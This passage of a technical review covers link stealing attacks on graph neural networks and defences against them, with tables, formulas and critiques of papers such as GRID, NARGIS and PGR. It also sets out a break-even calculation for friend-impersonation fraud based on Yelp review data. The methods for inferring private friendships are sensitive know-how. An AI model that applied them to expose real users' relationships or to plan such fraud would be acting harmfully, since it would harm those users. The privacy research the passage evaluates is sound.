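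An attacker who sees the model's class probabilities can also guess only about pairs on which the model is confident. Agbaje and Olufowobi define a node's margin as the gap between its two largest class probabilities, and a pair's confidence as the smaller of its two margins. On Cora, recall was 32.3% among the more confident pairs and 8.4% among the less confident ones. On Citeseer, it was 28.3% and 14.8%. Choosing confident pairs didn't help on Pubmed, where recall stayed near zero.

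### Pairs that the model puts in the same class

The attack ranks pairs much less accurately when the model predicts the same class for both nodes. On Cora, its AUC was 0.746 for these pairs and 0.923 for cross-class pairs. This limits the attack considerably, since most links in a homophilous network join nodes of the same class.

Agbaje and Olufowobi's explanation starts from the geometry of posteriors. Suppose the posterior $p$ favours class $a$ and the posterior $q$ favours class $b$. By the definition of the margin $m$, $p_a - p_b \ge m(p)$ and $q_b - q_a \ge m(q)$. Adding these gives $(p_a - q_a) + (q_b - p_b) \ge m(p) + m(q)$, and the left side can't exceed the Manhattan distance between the two posteriors. So

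$$\|p-q\|_1 \ge m(p) + m(q).$$

Two users with posteriors (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) each have a margin of 0.7 between their top two classes, so their posteriors must be at least 1.4 apart in L1 distance. Two users with the same predicted class have no such minimum. If the model is 98% sure about both, their posteriors are nearly identical whether or not they are friends, and the only evidence of a link is in how the remaining 2% is divided among the other classes.

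This explains the difficulty with same-class pairs. Contrary to the paper's suggestion, it doesn't explain why cross-class links are easier to find, because the minimum distance applies to linked and unlinked cross-class pairs alike. Something must bring the linked pairs closer together, and an earlier paper, discussed below, explains this better.

To recover the evidence in the small probabilities, Agbaje and Olufowobi use a method they call per-class whitening. For each predicted class $c$, the attacker:

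1. takes the square root of every probability in the posteriors, which enlarges the small ones relative to the large ones;
2. computes the average $\mu_c$ of these lists and their covariance, which records how much they vary in each direction;
3. builds a matrix $W_c$ that shrinks the directions with a lot of variation and stretches those with little;
4. replaces each posterior $p$ with $z = W_c(\sqrt{p} - \mu_c)$ and computes distances between the new lists.

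Cross-class pairs keep their original distances. The method requires no known links.

A gain is expected because the directions in which posteriors vary most are often not the ones that reveal links. For a graph attention network on Cora, two directions captured almost all of the variation, but capturing most of the difference between linked and unlinked pairs took four to six. The directions also differed between classes by roughly 30 to 60 degrees, and a matrix fitted on one class often made the attack worse on another.

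The table gives the results of attacking a GCN using correlation distance on same-class pairs. CS is a network of researchers who have published together, Photo is the Amazon network from earlier sections, and Products is a far larger graph with 12.4 million scored pairs.

| Graph | AUC | AUC after whitening | Recall at 0.1% false positives | Recall after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.747 | 0.862 | 22.9% | 23.8% |
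| Citeseer | 0.835 | 0.895 | 22.1% | 16.9% |
| Pubmed | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AIDS | 0.691 | 0.779 | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Photo | 0.850 | 0.795 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| CS | 0.712 | 0.832 | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Products | 0.593 | 0.784 | 10.6% | 16.0% |

Whitening raised the AUC on five of the seven graphs and recall on four. The gain also depends on the distance used. On Citeseer, whitening nearly doubled recall with Euclidean distance, from 17.6% to 33.5%, but lowered it with correlation distance. An attacker with no known links cannot tell which distance works best, so the best figure for each graph is not achievable in practice.

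Results on Pubmed and Citeseer show that a higher AUC doesn't necessarily bring more confident guesses about links. Agbaje and Olufowobi attribute the Pubmed result to the model's unusually confident predictions. On Pubmed, the highest-scoring unlinked pairs have very similar scores, and small changes in their order determine where the strict threshold falls.

The Products result is the most reliable of the seven because its test on millions of pairs can measure a rate of 0.1%. It also depends heavily on the architecture, as recall after whitening stayed below 1% against a graph attention network and GraphSAGE, whichever distance was used.

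### What a link changes between classes

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Uneven Vulnerability of Link Stealing Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, had already asked how much difference a link makes to a pair of users. Suppose each user has a single number, about 0 for users in one class and about 1 for users in the other. One layer of the plain averaging used for the chain of four users mixes each user's number with their friends' numbers. Ana is in the first class and Ben is in the second, and each has three friends in their own class. If they don't know each other, the layer leaves Ana at 0 and Ben at 1. If they are friends, Ana's average becomes 1/5 and Ben's becomes 4/5, so the link cuts the gap between them from 1 to 0.6. If both were in the first class, their averages would be about 0 with or without the link, and the only trace of the link would be in how the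 two differ from a typical member of the class.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that the scores of linked and unlinked pairs follow two normal curves with the same spread $\sigma$ and averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. An attack with false positive rate $\alpha$ and recall $\beta$ then has vulnerability

$$V = z_{1-\alpha} + z_{\beta} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma},$$

where $z_x$ is the point below which a share $x$ of a standard normal curve lies. $V$ is the number of spreads between the two averages, and it's the same for every threshold. They show that for a model with two classes, the expected difference in $V$ between cross-class and same-class pairs equals the distance between the classes' average embeddings, divided by the spread within a class, times a factor that depends on homophily and on how many links the nodes have.

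A more accurate model, which keeps the classes further apart, therefore also leaks more unevenly. The theorem concerns only the absolute size of the difference, so it does not show which kind of pair is more exposed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on ten public graphs, cross-class pairs had the higher AUC in most cases. The AUC gap between groups reached about 25% on Credit, a graph of people with credit accounts. GraphSAGE models leaked less, and less unevenly, than the other two architectures. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because GraphSAGE samples only some of each node's neighbours.

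The links in Credit join people with similar characteristics, such as spending patterns. Nobody had a reason to hide these links, so the 25% is weak evidence of how exposed friendships are.

The assumption of normal curves is also least reliable at very low false positive rates, where it matters most. Under that assumption, an AUC of 0.873 implies a recall of about 7% at a 0.1% false positive rate. Agbaje and Olufowobi measured that AUC on Pubmed, but recall at that false positive rate was zero.

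Zhang and colleagues also built an attack that uses a separate threshold for each group. A pair's score is 1 minus the distance between its posteriors. For same-class pairs, the attacker keeps the ordinary K-means threshold $\tau$. For cross-class pairs, the attacker uses

$$\tau_{\text{cross}} = \alpha\tau + (1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ now stands for the share of all pairs that are cross-class. This moves the threshold towards 1, the strictest possible value, on the reasoning that people in different classes are rarely linked. On COX2 with Euclidean distance it moved from 0.73 to 0.91.

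On the PROTEINS graph, the attack's accuracy on cross-class pairs with cosine distance rose from 63.39% to 98.22%, but its overall accuracy only rose from 51.10% to 51.41%, which is about chance. Together, these changes imply that only about 1% of the test pairs were cross-class. Accuracy on cross-class pairs was also exactly 97.91% with five of the eight distances, as one would expect if the stricter threshold labelled every such pair as unlinked and nearly all of them were. In that case, the attack correctly labelled unlinked pairs but found no links. The AUCs are better evidence of uneven exposure than this accuracy.

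### Whose friendships are more exposed

A model's classes may mean little to its users. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Disparate Vulnerability in Link Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, grouped links by who the people are. They ran Attack-3 and Attack-6 on three social network graphs (Facebook, Pokec and Spammer) with 20% of the links known. The table gives the share of pairs that Attack-3 classified correctly when the target was a GCN. Every group had equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, so guessing would score 0.5.

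| Graph | Two women | A woman and a man | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.888 | 0.875 | 0.748 |
| Pokec | 0.688 | 0.635 | 0.578 |
| Spammer | 0.561 | 0.613 | 0.786 |

Friendships between women were the most exposed on Facebook and Pokec but the least exposed on Spammer, so gender itself can't be the cause. In every case, the most exposed group was the one with the lowest density. (The paper's text attributes the Spammer figures to Attack-6, which did worse on that network.)

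Zhong and colleagues checked this on 1,000 random pieces of each graph. The attack did worse on denser pieces (the correlation between density and success was between −0.57 and −0.74), while a piece's size made no difference. It did better in pieces where linked people shared more of their neighbours, and worse in pieces whose links lie on many of the network's shortest paths.

Their explanation is that a GNN averages over neighbours. In a plain average that includes the user, each friend gets a quarter of the weight if the user has three friends, and about 2% if the user has 50. A single friendship therefore affects both people's outputs more in a sparse group.

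To test for cause and effect, they added or removed links until a group sparser than the whole graph became denser than it, or the reverse. Being denser lowered a group's chance of being more exposed than the whole graph by 32 to 48 percentage points. Density had the largest effect of the three properties, but adding links also changes how many neighbours people share, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of density.

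Density seems to explain differences within a network better than differences between networks. About 5% of possible links exist in the Facebook graph, compared with 0.1% in Pokec and 0.05% in Spammer, yet the attack did best on Facebook. The sparsity of a platform's network is therefore a poor predictor of how exposed the platform is.

Zhong and colleagues chose not to measure recall at a low false positive rate, arguing that a single threshold for the whole graph gives each group a different false positive rate, so the recalls aren't comparable. Setting a separate threshold for each group would solve this problem, and Agbaje and Olufowobi did so for same-class and cross-class pairs. Without recall at a low false positive rate for each group, the results show whose friendships are easier to classify on average, but not whose an attacker could identify with confidence. The two could differ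 because a sparse group has more unlinked pairs per link, and so more chances for false alarms.

### Evidence from deployed services

All of this evidence comes from laboratory studies in which the researchers trained the target models themselves, nearly always on public datasets. Zhang and colleagues name Amazon and Google as providers of prediction services that return only outputs, and Agbaje and Olufowobi name Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, but neither team attacked a live service. There is no documented case of anyone stealing links from a deployed GNN.

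The absence of reported link stealing attacks on real services is weak evidence that none have happened. An attacker who compares posteriors sends only ordinary queries, and a user whose friendship was exposed would have no way to tell that a model was the source. It does mean that nobody has measured how the attacks perform under the conditions of a real service, which may limit queries or return only a label.

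A live network also changes during an attack. If users add friends between two queries, the model's predictions for them change for reasons unrelated to the attacker's probe, which adds noise to attacks like LinkTeller. *GNNBleed* (2023) tests query-based attacks on two real and two synthetic graphs that change during the attack, and describes itself as the first study to do so.

### Finding friends without a GNN

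An attacker may not need the model's outputs if other data reveal friendships. Most review platforms don't list a person's friends, according to *Online Reviews Risk Cyberattacks*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, but people's reviews are public. Leng et al. (2026), in *When Behavioral Data Betrays Users*, tried to infer friendships on Yelp from the lengths of users' reviews of each business. Their data covered 2,234 users with 20,332 friendships in Pennsylvania and 2,065 users with 14,257 friendships in Louisiana.

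They model a user's action $a_i$, here the length of a review, as

$$a_i = b_i + \beta\sum_j G_{ij}\,a_j,$$

where $b_i$ is the user's own inclination, $G_{ij}$ is the strength of the tie between users $i$ and $j$, and $\beta$ sets how much people influence each other. The attacker sees the actions for many businesses and looks for the ties that would best explain them.

Actions alone can't establish whether two users are connected if both users' inclinations are unknown. Leng et al. show that one can strengthen the tie between any two such users, adjust their inclinations to compensate, and get exactly the same actions. Two people who review the same restaurants may be friends or may just have the same tastes. Without any known friendships, an attacker must know the inclinations of all users but one to recover the network exactly. In practice, the attacker gets a ranking of likely friends,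 much like the output of a similarity attack on a GNN. In the Yelp test, Leng et al. also set $\beta$ using the true friendship network, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

They then estimate how accurate such guesses must be to make money. In their scenario, a fraudster sends each victim a message that appears to come from a friend. If the guess about the friendship is right, the message succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$ and brings in \$581 on average. With $M$ messages at a cost of $c$ each and fixed costs of $C$, the fraud breaks even at a precision of

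$$\frac{Mc + C}{581\,p\,M}.$$

For 5,000 messages at 5 cents each and fixed costs of \$4,040, the break-even precision is about 1.5%. An attack with 3.5% precision, like the first one in the 10,000-user network, would bring in about \$10,000 and cost \$4,290, so large-scale fraud can be profitable even when precision is far too low to expose any one friendship.

This depends heavily on the assumed 10% success rate. With the lowest costs Leng et al. consider, the break-even precision for 5,000 messages is about 0.5%, and random guesses among their Yelp users would be right 0.7% to 0.8% of the time. A fraudster would then profit without inferring anything, which suggests the assumed rate is too high. At a success rate of 1%, the 1.5% threshold rises to 15%, and the fraudster would need a much better attack.

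## Defences judged by experiment

Some defences against link stealing have a proven limit on what any attacker can learn. For others, the designers run known attacks with and without the defence and report how much worse the attacks do. These tests can overstate the protection because the attacks were usually designed by people unaware of the defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to suit.

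A defence that defeats the usual attack may give little protection against an attacker who knows about it. Suppose a defence makes the outputs of linked users less alike than those of unlinked users. The usual attack, which predicts links between users with similar outputs, then ranks most pairs the wrong way round, and its AUC might fall to 0.1. An attacker who knows about the defence can reverse the ranking and get an AUC of 0.9.

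### Returning only the two largest probabilities

The simplest defence is to release less of the model's output. He et al. limited the model's answer for each node to its two largest probabilities and ran Attack-3, the classifier trained on known links. The attack remained strong on both datasets, with its AUC falling from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer and from 0.961 to 0.855 on AIDS.

Truncation weakens the attack so little because the two largest probabilities usually make up nearly all of the total. If a paper's posterior is (0.90, 0.07, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005), truncation removes 3% of the total, and distances between such lists barely change. On Pubmed, which has three classes, the two largest probabilities determine the third because all three add up to 1. Attack-3 also trains on the outputs the attacker receives, so it can adjust to the truncation without extra effort. The attack probably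 weakened more on AIDS because the small probabilities mattered more there. Whitening, which enlarges them, also helped the attacker on that graph.

A service that returns only predicted labels still leaks some information about links. On Cora, checking whether two papers have the same predicted label gives an AUC of about 0.8. This leak is weak in practice because each class contains hundreds of papers, most of which are not linked to each other. But the AUC is a useful baseline for testing defences that keep the labels accurate. If an attack on such a defence gets an AUC well below 0.8 on Cora, it did not use all the information still available in the outputs.

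### Making linked pairs look like distant ones

*GRID* adds noise to the posteriors a trained model returns, without changing the model itself. It aims to make the posteriors of a linked pair about as similar as those of a pair a few links apart (three by default). If it pushed linked pairs as far apart as possible, an attacker could reverse the ranking and guess that the least similar pairs are linked.

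The method first estimates the average similarity of pairs three links apart, where similarity is the sum of cosine similarity and correlation. It then goes through the links from most to least similar, skips those already below that average, and makes sure that at least one end of each remaining link is in a set of "core" nodes. Only core nodes receive noise. For a core node $i$ with posterior $v_i$, the method looks for the noise $s_i$ that minimises

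$$D_i = \sum_{j\ \text{linked to}\ i} \text{sim}(v_i+s_i,\,v_j)\;-\sum_{k\ \text{three links from}\ i} \text{sim}(v_i+s_i,\,v_k).$$

Adding noise only to core nodes saves time and can also protect links better, because separately computed noise at both ends of a link can cancel out. On Pubmed, adding noise to 3,201 of the 19,717 nodes took about 6,800 seconds instead of 45,000 and lowered the accuracy of Attack-0 to 61.4%, compared with 68.3% when every node got noise.

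GRID's designers call it the first defence of its kind with a formal guarantee of utility. It guarantees that each node's most probable class stays the same, that the noisy posterior is still a valid probability distribution, and that the absolute changes to a posterior add up to no more than a budget $\theta$, set to 0.4 in the main tests. The model's accuracy therefore cannot fall, but its confidence can. Under this budget, a posterior of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) may come back as (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), so a customer who reviews every account scoring above 0.6 would miss this one. The guarantee covers only utility, and the designers say their evidence for privacy is empirical.

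GRID was tested on three citation graphs and two chemical ones. The table gives the attacks' AUCs against a GCN. In Attack-6, the attacker knows the node attributes and some of the links.

| Graph | Attack-0, no defence | Attack-0, GRID | Attack-6, no defence | Attack-6, GRID | Attack-6 adapted to GRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.942 | 0.691 | 0.981 | 0.711 | 0.792 |
| Cora | 0.930 | 0.685 | 0.964 | 0.704 | 0.793 |
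| Pubmed | 0.869 | 0.675 | 0.970 | 0.708 | 0.774 |
| AIDS | 0.701 | 0.592 | 0.979 | 0.739 | 0.723 |
| ENZYMES | 0.631 | 0.564 | 0.891 | 0.681 | 0.715 |

(The attack accuracies in the paper are harder to use. On AIDS without a defence, Attack-0 has a precision of 52.7% and a recall of 97.6%, which on a balanced test implies an accuracy of about 55%, but the paper gives 75.1%.)

These are big drops, but two of them may overstate the protection. On Cora, both attacks score below the 0.8 that comes from comparing labels, which GRID guarantees not to change. On Citeseer, Attack-6 scores 0.711, but He and colleagues got 0.878 there from the attributes alone, which GRID doesn't alter. An attacker would apparently do better by ignoring the noisy posteriors, so the 0.711 measures how badly the noise misled a particular classifier. Attack-6 also did slightly worse under GRID than Attack-1 on both graphs,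 which is odd because Attack-1 is the one whose attacker knows neither attributes nor links.

The designers did test an adaptive attacker, who knows that GRID imitates pairs three links apart and labels those pairs as linked when training the classifier. Recall rose to between 71% and 77%, while precision fell below 60%, and the designers take this trade-off as a sign of robustness. But the AUC rose on four of the five graphs, by 0.08 on Citeseer and 0.09 on Cora. (On the other three graphs the AUC equals the recall to the third decimal, which may be a copying error.) The attacker's strategy is also strange, since its training labels teach the classifier to confuse the two groups it should separate. The designers concede that this is only one example and that attackers may devise stronger schemes.

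The objective itself may help such an attacker. As written, $D_i$ keeps falling even after linked pairs have become less similar than distant ones, and only the constraints on the noise limit how far this goes. With a large enough budget, linked pairs could end up unusually dissimilar, which is the pattern GRID was meant to avoid.

GRID protects less against attacks that change the input. Its designers tested such attacks on a graph attention network, recomputing the noise after each change to the graph. On Citeseer, LinkTeller's precision fell from 83.6% to 58.7%, but it still found 75.0% of the links, down from 84.0%. The two-account attack from *Devil in Disguise* still found 83.5% of the links, with a precision of 64.2%. The paper reports the same AUCs on all five graphs for LinkTeller under GRID as it does elsewhere for a similarity attack, so one set must be wrong.

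### Fake nodes with learned attributes

Node injection is a way to attack a GNN, and Mostafiz, Karim and Bertino (2025), in *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy*, tried it as a defence. Their method, NARGIS, divides the graph into clusters and attaches one fake node to the centre of each, for a total of 10 on Cora, 20 on Citeseer and 60 on Pubmed. Sparser graphs get more. The fake nodes start with attributes of zero, and a training loop with three stages adjusts them:

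1. The GNN trains on the enlarged graph to classify nodes.
2. A stand-in attacker trains to recognise links from the GNN's posteriors.
3. With the GNN's weights frozen, the fake attributes change so that linked nodes get less similar posteriors and the stand-in attacker makes more mistakes, while each node's true class keeps a high probability.

The loop runs ten times, but the stand-in attacker trains only in the first round. Mostafiz and colleagues explain that retraining it would make it adaptive, which is outside their threat model and would "unnecessarily weaken the defense's power". If the defence cannot withstand a simple attacker who retrains, a real attacker who retrains is also a problem.

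They tested NARGIS on the three citation graphs against all eight of the 2020 attacks and LinkTeller. These are some of the results for the basic version, with the AUC of Attack-0:

| Graph and model | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, fake nodes | AUC, no defence | AUC, fake nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 0.787 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Cora, GCN | 0.793 | 0.852 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Citeseer, GraphSAGE | 0.687 | 0.584 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
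| Pubmed, GCN | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The rise in accuracy on Cora probably comes from longer training rather than from the fake nodes. The defended models trained for up to ten cycles of 200 rounds, while the undefended ones trained for 200 rounds in total.

The fake nodes usually lowered accuracy a lot when they lowered the AUC a lot. On Pubmed with a GCN, a version tuned for privacy brought the AUC down to 0.57, but accuracy fell by 24 points, to about 0.55. One of the differential privacy defences in the same comparison had a worse trade-off, with an AUC of 0.56 at an accuracy of 0.458. On Citeseer with a graph attention network, randomising the links worked better than adding fake nodes. At an accuracy of about 0.30, the AUC was about 0.68 with randomised links and 0.74 with fake nodes.

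The method hardly affects LinkTeller on GraphSAGE, where the attack's AUC on Citeseer fell from 0.99 to 0.97. Mostafiz and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which is based on how similar posteriors are and not on how much nodes influence each other. A simpler reason to expect this result is that the graph still contains all the real links and the model still passes messages along them.

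Mostafiz and colleagues argue that their fake-node defence strikes the best balance between accuracy and privacy, but they find it to be the best defence mostly for GraphSAGE and never for the GCN. Their results support the narrower claim that it can beat link randomisation in some settings, mainly with GraphSAGE and against similarity attacks. The defence may be limited by how few nodes it reaches. In a two-layer model, a fake node's attributes affect only the cluster centre and the centre's neighbours. Ten fake nodes on Cora therefore directly affect a small part of the graph, and the defence can influence the remaining papers only through the model's weights.

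They also ran each evaluation three times with the same random seed, so the averages say little about how much the results would vary.

### Training on a graph without the real links

*Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* proposes Private Graph Reconstruction (PGR), which aims to stop an attacker from recovering the whole graph. PGR trains the released model on an artificial graph that contains none of the real links.

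The owner first trains an ordinary GNN on the real graph and records the labels it predicts. The artificial graph starts with all the nodes and no links. In each round, the new model takes one training step, and the procedure estimates how much adding each possible link would help the new model reproduce the recorded labels. It sets the estimate for every real link to zero, adds the most helpful of the other possible links, and repeats. An artificial graph with 30% as many links as the original was enough to preserve accuracy on Citeseer, and 3% was enough on Emory, a dense college social network.

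To measure the leak, the designers give the attacker the true number of links, let the attacker name that many pairs, and compute the overlap, which is the number of links in both the real and guessed graphs divided by the number in either. On 100-node pieces of Cora with a GCN, ranking pairs by posterior similarity gave an overlap of 28.1%, and ranking them by influence gave 100%. With PGR these fell to 3.0% and 0.8%, compared with 1.7% for random guessing. On Emory, the best attack against PGR still reached 12.5%, compared with 10.1% for guessing. PGR reduced accuracy only slightly. The paper's introduction puts the greatest loss at 0.1%, but its results include a loss of 0.87%, for GraphSAGE on Emory.

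The designers also tested PGR on individual links, using 500 linked and 500 unlinked pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs classified correctly when the target is a GCN.

| Graph | 2020 similarity attack, no defence | 2020 similarity attack, PGR | Two-account attack, no defence | Two-account attack, PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.9 | 66.1 | 100.0 | 49.7 |
| Citeseer | 88.1 | 61.2 | 100.0 | 51.0 |

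PGR's result against the two-account attack follows from its design. The released model passes messages along artificial links only, so changing one user's data cannot affect another's prediction through a real friendship. An attacker who measures influence perfectly will recover the artificial graph. This holds for any influence attack, so the case for PGR is stronger here than a test result alone would make it.

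The case for PGR is weaker against similarity attacks. Comparing true labels alone would correctly classify about 81% of such pairs on Cora, and PGR builds the new model to reproduce the old one's predicted labels. The model misclassifies about one paper in six, so comparing predicted labels might do a little worse than 81%, but it would probably still beat 66%.

PGR's designers tested an adaptive attacker, but only on recovering the graph. The attacker, who knows that the artificial and real graphs share no links, runs the attack once to infer the artificial graph, rules out those pairs, and runs it again on the rest. The overlap rose by at most 0.4 percentage points. The small gain is unsurprising, because on the whole of Cora the first run rules out at most about 4,900 of 3.7 million pairs.

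A more ambitious attacker might exploit the fact that the procedure always adds the most helpful pair that isn't a real link. If the attacker could reproduce the helpfulness scores, any high-scoring pair that the procedure had passed over would have to be a real link. This would require good knowledge of the owner's training run. The designers did not test this attack, and they list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

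The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it adds one link per round and scores every possible pair each time. Its designers suggest splitting very large graphs into pieces.

### Penalising link information in every layer

The defence in *Beyond Homophily*, called MC-GPB, keeps the real graph but trains the model to retain less of it. This matters most when an attacker can see the hidden layers as well as the posteriors. In each training step, the method randomly deletes some links, runs the model on what is left, and minimises

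$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \sum_{\ell} \beta_p^{(\ell)}\, d\big(\hat{A}^{(\ell)}, A\big) + \sum_{\ell} \beta_c^{(\ell)}\, d\big(H^{(\ell)}, H^{(\ell+1)}\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification error. $H^{(\ell)}$ holds the nodes' representations in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the graph an attacker would guess from that layer by taking the dot product of each pair of representations and mapping it to a number between 0 and 1. The function $d$ is centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between nodes in one set of representations match those in another, ignoring overall scale. The second term therefore penalises a layer if dot products of its representations would reveal the true links $A$, and the third discourages each layer from passing on all the information it received. The weights $\beta$ set the balance between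 privacy and accuracy. A variant for heterophilic graphs adds a penalty for links between nodes with different labels.

The experiments cover nine datasets (citation, political, web, air-traffic and chemical graphs) and four architectures. The attacks include similarity measures, trained classifiers and the paper's own white-box attack, which adjusts a candidate graph until the model's layers respond to it as they did to the real one. The defence lowered the AUC of reconstruction, and the paper describes the losses in accuracy as minor.

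The paper claims no formal privacy guarantee, and says that the defence's effectiveness has been shown only by experiment and depends on tuning. It also notes that the penalty matches the measure of leakage used in the evaluation. This somewhat favours the defence, since a model trained to hide links from dot-product comparisons may still reveal them when nodes are compared in another way. The paper also considers a white-box attacker who starts with better guesses about which links join different classes, and reports that the variant for heterophilic graphs still works against this attacker. A harder test would be an attacker who trains a model on a shadow graph with the same defence, then trains a classifier to find any links still visible in its layers.

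The paper's theory also generalises the argument about labels. No attack can recover more information about the links than the released data contain, because processing data never adds information. If the labels carry information about the links, a representation that determines the labels must carry at least as much. The paper therefore separates the leakage that is unavoidable in a useful representation from the excess that a defence might remove.

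The method is limited to fairly small graphs because each step compares every pair of nodes in every layer. For a million users, that would mean about a trillion scores per layer.

### Keeping the graph in protected hardware

If an app runs its GNN on users' own phones or laptops, the attacker may own the device and read the graph from its memory. To address this, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph in the Vault*, split the model in two. The larger part runs in ordinary memory and uses a substitute graph. The smaller part, which holds the real links, corrects the larger part's results inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the device cannot read. They report an accuracy loss of under 2% on Intel's version of this hardware.

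The protected area protects the stored graph and the intermediate results that depend on it, which noise on the posteriors could not do. It does not by itself protect the outputs, because Attack-0 would still work on full posteriors computed from the real links. Returning only labels removes most of that signal, though the labels still reveal which users are in the same class. An adaptive attacker could also alter one user's attributes and watch for changes in other users' labels, a cruder version of LinkTeller.

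### The defences side by side

The effects below are not directly comparable, because the tests used different attacks, models and measures.

| Defence | Attack faced | Effect on the attack | Cost | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest probabilities only | Attack-3 | AUC 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer, 0.961 to 0.855 on AIDS | Smaller probabilities withheld, labels unchanged | The classifier can train on truncated outputs |
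| *GRID* | Attack-6 | AUC 0.964 to 0.704 on Cora | Labels unchanged, probabilities distorted | Yes, in one weak form, and the AUC on Cora rose to 0.793 |
| Fake nodes, Mostafiz and colleagues | Attack-0 on a GCN | AUC 0.94 to 0.90 on Cora, 0.87 to 0.80 on Pubmed | Accuracy up 6 points on Cora, down 11 on Pubmed | No, excluded by design |
| PGR | Similarity and two-account attacks on 1,000 pairs | Accuracy 84.9% to 66.1% and 100% to 49.7% on Cora | Accuracy loss of at most 0.87% | Only when recovering the whole graph |
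| MC-GPB, *Beyond Homophily* | Similarity measures, trained classifiers, white-box reconstruction | Lower AUC | Minor loss of accuracy | Only by guessing better which links join different classes |
| Protected hardware | Attacker who can read the device's memory | Real links stay in the protected area | Accuracy loss under 2% | An adaptive attacker would target the answers |

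## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy provides proofs that can cover attackers whom the designers of a defence never thought of. The model's owner adds enough random noise that the presence or absence of one record hardly changes the probability of anything an outsider could see. For a graph, the record is usually a single link, and the guarantee is called edge differential privacy.

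### The definition

Take two undirected graphs with adjacency matrices $A$ and $A'$ that are identical except that one has a link the other lacks. As Wu, Long and colleagues define it, a randomised procedure $M$ is ε-edge differentially private if, for every such pair of graphs and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(A)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(A')\in S].$$

Suppose an output has a 2% chance of appearing when Ana and Ben are friends. At ε = 1 the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is 2.7, so the same output must have at least a 0.74% chance of appearing when they are not. At ε = 0 the two chances are equal and the output reveals nothing about the friendship. At ε = 5 they may differ by a factor of up to 148, and at ε = 10 by a factor of up to 22,000.

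To turn this into a limit on attackers, let $S$ be all the outputs that would make an attacker answer "linked". The left side is then the attacker's chance of detecting a real link, and the right side contains the chance of a false alarm if that link did not exist. So for any attack on the pair,

$$\text{recall} \le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false positive rate}.$$

An attacker who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 unlinked pairs can find at most 0.27% of the links at ε = 1 and 15% at ε = 5. At ε = 7 the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the attacker.

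*GAP* (Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2022) relies on two other properties that matter for GNNs. First, anything computed from a private output, without going back to the graph, has the same guarantee. Second, if the owner runs the private procedure $k$ times on the same graph, the total privacy loss can reach $k\varepsilon$. Many methods also use a looser version of the definition, which adds a tiny failure probability δ to the right side of the inequality.

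### Why private training is not enough

The standard way to train a neural network privately is to limit each record's effect on the training updates and add noise to those updates. The finished weights then reveal little about any one record. For an ordinary network, this also protects the answers to queries, because the network does not use its training data after training.

A GNN uses the data again when it makes predictions. To classify Ana, it reads the real links around her. Sajadmanesh and colleagues point out that this can expose links even when the weights are private. Training is also harder to make private, because one link affects the predictions for many nodes and the training error doesn't split into one part per record.

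A GNN's embeddings can reveal links even when its weights are private. Random weights contain no information about any graph, so they are perfectly private. *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similarity attack on the embeddings from untrained two-layer GCNs. On Cora, the attack's AUC was 0.998, compared with 0.978 after training and 0.803 for comparing node attributes directly.

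### Adding noise to the graph itself

Wu, Long and colleagues avoid the problem by perturbing the graph once, before training, and using only the perturbed version to train the model and answer queries. An attacker can then send any number of queries without weakening the guarantee, and even a perfect LinkTeller attack would recover only the perturbed graph. If the model runs on a new graph, the owner perturbs that one too. The two graphs share no links, so the guarantee remains ε for each link.

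They tested two ways to perturb a graph. EdgeRand, which they adapted from earlier work on clustering, keeps the true adjacency matrix entry for each pair of nodes with probability $1-s$, and otherwise tosses a fair coin to decide whether the pair is linked. A real link therefore appears with probability $1-s/2$ and a false one with probability $s/2$. Differential privacy requires the ratio of these probabilities to be at most $e^\varepsilon$. The smallest $s$ that satisfies this is $2/(e^\varepsilon+1)$, which is 0.538 at ε = 1.

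EdgeRand therefore flips 27% of the entries at ε = 1. Nearly all entries in a sparse graph are 0, so nearly all the flips create false links, and more than a quarter of all pairs end up linked however few were linked originally. Cora has 5,429 links among 3.67 million pairs. EdgeRand would keep about 3,970 of those links and add about 984,000 false ones. The average paper would go from 4 neighbours to 730, of which 3 were real. Message passing would then average over about a quarter of the graph for each paper, so every paper's representation would be close to the average.

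The number of false links EdgeRand adds grows with the square of the number of nodes. A network of a million users with 20 friends each has 10 million links, and EdgeRand at ε = 1 would add about 134 billion false ones. When Wu, Long and colleagues tested it on Flickr, they ran out of memory on an 11 GB graphics card at every ε from 1 to 4.

LapGraph is designed to keep the graph sparse. It uses a small part of the privacy budget ε to make a noisy count of the links, $T$. It then adds noise from a Laplace distribution to every entry of the adjacency matrix and keeps the $T$ largest entries as links. The probability density of Laplace noise falls by a constant factor for each unit of distance from zero. Adding or removing a link changes its entry by exactly 1, so the owner can choose the spread of the noise to make that factor match $e^\varepsilon$.

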